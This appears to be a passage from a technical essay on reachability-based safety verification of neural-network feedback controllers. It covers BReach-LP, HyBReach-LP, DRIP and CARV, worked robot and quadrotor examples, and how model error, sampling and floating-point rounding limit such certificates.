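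The system never leaves the complement of the target once it is there. In the appendix of the journal paper, Rober and colleagues call the target itself invariant, which usually means that a system can't leave the set once it is inside. The proof doesn't show that. In the scalar example, with x⁺ = x + u, X_T = [0, 1] and π(x) = 0.5 · max(0, x), the exact set P = [0, 2/3] lies inside the target, so no state enters the target from outside. But the state 0.8, which is in the target, moves to 1.2, which is outside it.

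The same example shows how tight the bound may have to be. BReach-LP's [−1/4, 2/3] extends outside the target, so it doesn't certify safety. DRIP's refinement moves the lower end closer to 0 with every round but never reaches it. A cut at 0 or a binary variable gives [0, 2/3], which lies inside the target and so certifies safety. The lower end has to be exact here because the controller leaves states just below 0 where they are. If a controller pushes nearby states away from the obstacle, the bound can be somewhat looser.

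Rober and colleagues also prove a more general result. If a later bound, say P̄₋₂, lies inside the target, then X_T and P̄₋₁ together contain every earlier backward set, and a machine that starts outside both is safe for all time. Suppose the scalar machine's controller outputs −2.5x, so that x⁺ = −1.5x, and the target is [−0.5, 1]. The one-step set, [−2/3, 1/3], isn't inside the target, but the two-step set, [−2/9, 4/9], is. The target and the one-step set together cover [−2/3, 1], so any start outside that interval is safe.

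Their lemma requires the later bound to lie inside an exact set, and the target is usually the only exact set available. With BReach-LP, the later bound can lie inside an earlier box instead, because each box contains all predecessors of the box before it. For instance, if P̄₋₃ lies inside P̄₋₁, then X_T, P̄₋₁ and P̄₋₂ together contain all their own predecessors. This argument fails for HyBReach-LP, whose boxes only have to contain states that go on to reach the original target.

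### A robot that can pass on either side

The main test of the multi-step certificate uses a ground robot whose state is its position on a plane and whose inputs are its horizontal and vertical velocities. Each step lasts one second, so x⁺ = x + u. The obstacle is the square from −1 to 1 in both directions. Rober and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of ten ReLUs on 100,000 samples of a rule that steers the robot around the obstacle, with each velocity clipped to between −1 and 1.

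When the starting set lies to the left of the obstacle and above the horizontal axis, every robot passes above the obstacle, and ordinary forward analysis certifies safety. When the starting set is centred on the axis, some robots pass above the obstacle and others below it. Forward analysis encloses all possible positions at each step in one convex set, which must also contain the points between the two groups. For example, if one robot could be at (0, 3) and another at (0, −3) at the same step, the set must also contain (0, 0), the centre of the obstacle.

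The forward analysis took 0.5 seconds and failed to certify safety. BReach-LP, with a 4 × 4 grid of cells, took 2.35 seconds to compute bounds for nine steps back from the obstacle. None of these bounds overlapped the starting set, so a robot that starts there can't be in the obstacle at any of those steps. In the journal paper, HyBReach-LP also certified safety, in 2.0 seconds with 12 guided cells.

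The control limits alone rule out a collision in the first three steps, so the network's behaviour matters only from the fourth step onwards. In the journal version, the starting square spans −5.5 to −4.5 horizontally. Its near edge is 3.5 from the obstacle, and the robot moves at most 1 per step.

Backward analysis succeeded here because the controller pushes the robot away from the obstacle, which keeps the backward sets small and close to it. But it has a similar weakness. If the states that lead to an obstacle formed two separate groups with a safe starting set between them, a single box around both groups would also cover the starting set and cause a false alarm.

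Akinwande and colleagues combine the two directions, using forward analysis for the first F steps and backward analysis from the obstacle for the remaining B. The machine is safe over all F + B steps if no forward set meets the obstacle and the last forward set meets none of the backward sets. They use mostly forward steps, 15 of 20 on the cart and 47 of 50 on the car, because a backward step usually takes more computation. For the ground robot, a natural division would be to use forward analysis until the two groups begin to separate and backward analysis for the remaining steps.

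### Would splitting the starting set be enough?

Forward analysis might do better if the analyst cut the starting set in two, so that every robot in one half goes above the obstacle and every robot in the other goes below. In both papers, Rober and colleagues reply that this works only if the cut exactly follows the network's dividing line between the two routes, which would be difficult in practice.

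That is right about a single cut, but it overstates the case against splitting. A ReLU network is continuous, so robots that start close enough together are still close together nine steps later, even if they start on opposite sides of a cut. If every starting state misses the obstacle by some margin at each of the nine steps, small enough cells will certify safety wherever the cuts fall, because the forward sets and the relaxation error shrink with the cells.

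The cost depends on how fast neighbouring robots separate. If the distance between them doubles at every step, a cell on the dividing line has to be 2⁹ = 512 times narrower than the largest spread that is acceptable at step nine. Each further step halves the width again. The rule that the network imitates also suggests what happens on the line itself. Its horizontal velocity is

1 + 2p_x / (p_x² + p_y²),

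clipped to between −1 and 1. This is zero at (−2, 0), so a robot that approaches along the axis stalls in front of the obstacle while its neighbours go round. Over a long enough horizon, any cell that straddles the line will contain robots that have stalled and others that have passed on both sides, and a convex set round them will cover the obstacle. In the long run, then, the reply holds.

*Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, a 2024 paper by Rober and How, shows that splitting can have drawbacks even when the trajectories stay together. Their forward method, CARV, normally computes each box from the one before, which is fast but accumulates error. When a box touches an obstacle, CARV recomputes it from an earlier box, covering several steps in a single computation. If necessary, it starts again from the starting set and uses a chain of these longer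 steps.

They tested CARV on a robot with three state variables, two circular obstacles and 52 steps of 0.2 seconds:

| Forward method | Time (s) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set split into 6 × 6 × 18 cells | 540 | safe, using all 32 GB of memory |
| All steps computed jointly | 390 | out of memory after 40 steps |
| Joint computation every ten steps | 9.71 | failed to certify |
| CARV, joining at most ten steps | 9.32 | safe |

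CARV needed no joint computation until after step 35, when a box overlapped the second obstacle. Rober and How then enlarged both obstacles to make the problem harder. Splitting worked with up to 0.11 added to each radius. CARV worked with up to 0.20, or up to 0.29 if it could compute 24 steps jointly. No method using boxes could have worked beyond 0.33.

CARV weakens the general case against forward analysis, but it doesn't solve the problem in the original example. It still uses one box per step, so if the robots split around an obstacle, even the tightest box covers the space between them. Rober and How note that the same idea could guide a backward method, though they describe only the forward version.

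### When a bound meets the starting set

To test whether the backward methods would detect a fault, Rober and colleagues deliberately retrained the linear robot's controller on faulty data, in which the robot drives towards the obstacle along the line y = −x. They ran ReBReach-LP with the starting set from which the robot always passes above the obstacle under the correct controller. The bounds for five and six steps back intersected the starting set, so the method could not certify safety, and in simulation the robot entered the obstacle after six seconds. In the journal paper, HyBReach-LP also did not certify a similar faulty controller.

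The simulation proves the danger here. An intersection with the outer bound alone may be a false alarm, because the bound may contain states that never reach the target. In the scalar example, a starting set from −0.2 to −0.1 lies entirely within BReach-LP's bound of [−1/4, 2/3], but the controller outputs 0 at those states and the machine never moves.

If the bounds overlap the set of starting states, the starting states outside all the bounds are still certified, so the analyst only has to examine the overlap. Using more cells or another round of refinement may remove the overlap. If not, simulating from states in it may reveal a real collision, as it did for the faulty robot. If simulation finds no collision, safety remains undecided, because a collision may begin from a state that wasn't sampled.

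An inner bound can prove without simulation that a state is dangerous. The 2021 formula gave [0, 1/2] for the scalar example, so a start at 0.3 must lead into the target. Computing the next state, 0.45, confirms this. Albool and Shoukry use inner bounds this way to certify which states of their HalfCheetah model lead to a fall.

With disturbances, even a state in the exact backward set may not lead to a collision. If only some disturbances drive the system from that state into the obstacle, the state is unsafe in the worst case, but most runs from it may still avoid the obstacle.

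### One step for all time

The nine-step certificate for the linear robot did not cover the tenth step. In the DRIP paper, Everett and colleagues covered it for the same robot, controller and obstacle. They divided the obstacle into a two-by-two grid of cells, bounded the states that reach each cell in one step, and enclosed the four bounds in one convex set. After 15 rounds of refinement, this set lay inside the obstacle.

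The robot can therefore be in the obstacle only if it started there. No further backward steps are necessary, and the paper's 400 simulated runs merely illustrate the result. Drawing a convex set around the four pieces doesn't affect this conclusion. The obstacle is itself convex, so if all four pieces fit inside it, the set around them does too.

This certificate depends very little on the operating region. The robot moves at most 1 in each direction per step, so every predecessor of the obstacle lies in the square from −2 to 2. If X contains that square and the actuators enforce the limits, the guarantee holds from any starting point on the plane.

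The other one-step certificate is for the journal paper's six-dimensional quadrotor. The quadrotor starts about 5 metres to one side of the obstacle and flies towards it at about 0.97 metres per second. HyBReach-LP computed bounds for six steps, and none of them intersected the starting set. The one-step bound lay inside the target, so, as Rober and colleagues point out, the analysis could have stopped after one step.

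This result doesn't rule out every collision with the obstacle, because the target is a box in all six variables and so limits velocities as well as positions. A quadrotor at the obstacle's position is in the target only if its velocity along every axis is between −1 and 1 metres per second. One that flies through the same place sideways at 1.5 metres per second is outside the target, so the certificate doesn't exclude it. The controller's training rule can command a sideways acceleration of 2, which takes the quadrotor from rest past the target's velocity limit in a single step. The simulated runs do clear the obstacle, but a target meant to represent a solid object should include every velocity in X.

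The certificate also relies on excluding some states beforehand. Consider the horizontal axis along which the quadrotor approaches, and take the corner of the target where p = 1 and v = −1. Solving the equations of motion backwards gives a predecessor with

p = 2 + 0.5u, v = −1 − u.

Both values lie between −1 and 1 only if u = −2. On this side, the training rule sets the input along this axis to 4, pointing outward, near the obstacle's centre and to 0 farther away, but never to −2. So if the network follows the rule, the predecessors of this corner are outside the target. By the earlier fixed-point argument, they exist unless the operating region or the control limits exclude them.

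In one such state, the quadrotor is 2 metres from the centre and approaching it at 4 metres per second. An outward input of 4 brings it to rest at the centre. Rober and colleagues don't give the operating region or the control limits for this test, so a reader can't tell which speeds the guarantee covers, though it may be reasonable to assume that the quadrotor never flies as fast as 4 metres per second.

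### What a certificate leaves out

Both certificates cover a run only while its states remain in X, so they no longer apply if the machine leaves X and later returns. For a guarantee over all time, the analyst also has to show that the machine can't leave X, or that it can't enter the target from outside X. The linear robot meets the second condition because of its speed limit, but the quadrotor needs a separate argument.

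The certificates also apply only at the sampling instants. In one second the linear robot could go from (−1.1, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1.1). Both points are outside the obstacle, but a straight path between them passes through (−0.8, 0.8), which is inside. The trained controller may never make such a move, but neither certificate rules it out. Extending the obstacle by 0.5 on every side would prevent this for the linear robot. It moves at most 1 along each axis per step, so a straight move that starts and ends outside the extended obstacle can't cut through a corner of the real one. Faster machines and curved paths need larger margins.

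Errors in the model are harder to handle. The LP methods treat A, B and c as exact, and the linear robot model simplifies a wheeled vehicle that has to turn before it can change direction. Albool and Shoukry warn that their linear model of HalfCheetah may diverge from the simulator over longer horizons, for instance when a foot touches the ground at a different moment. They also warn that their certificates do not guarantee the safety of a physical robot.

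If the analyst can bound such errors, the calculation can include them as a disturbance. For a linear machine, the problem is still an LP, but the next state includes an added variable w, limited to a known set. The disturbance makes the backward set larger. In the scalar example, a disturbance of up to 0.1 makes the set too large to fit inside [0, 1]. The all-time certificate then fails, as it should, because the disturbance can push a machine at −0.05 into the target. Sensor errors need similar treatment, since the proofs assume that the network receives the true state.

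Rounding affects both the controller and the software that analyses it, because the proofs use real numbers while computers store only a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which double-precision arithmetic can evaluate as 0 because the first addition rounds away the 1. Subtracting before adding would give the correct answer, 1. The output of a deployed network can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds its terms.

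Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much this matters for image classifiers. The certifier under test used exact arithmetic, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only when the permitted change to the image was about two millionths or less, and none at the sizes people use in practice. Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, but 24 of the 9,549 certified test images had a nearby image that the network classified differently.

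For an ordinary controller, rounding is probably a small concern when a clear gap separates the bounds from the starting set. It matters more for the all-time certificate if the bound and the target share an edge, as they do at 0 in the scalar example, because an error in the last digit can then change the result. LP solvers also stop within a small tolerance, so a reported minimum may be slightly too high and the box slightly too small. Widening each box by more than the solver's possible error is a simple precaution, as long as the certificate still holds with the wider boxes.

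All these results come from small networks. The linear robot's controller has 162 weights and biases, the quadrotor's has 623, and the one in the CARV test has about 1,200. The image classifiers that Albool and Shoukry analysed have up to 2.3 million parameters, but the outer bounds for the largest were loose.
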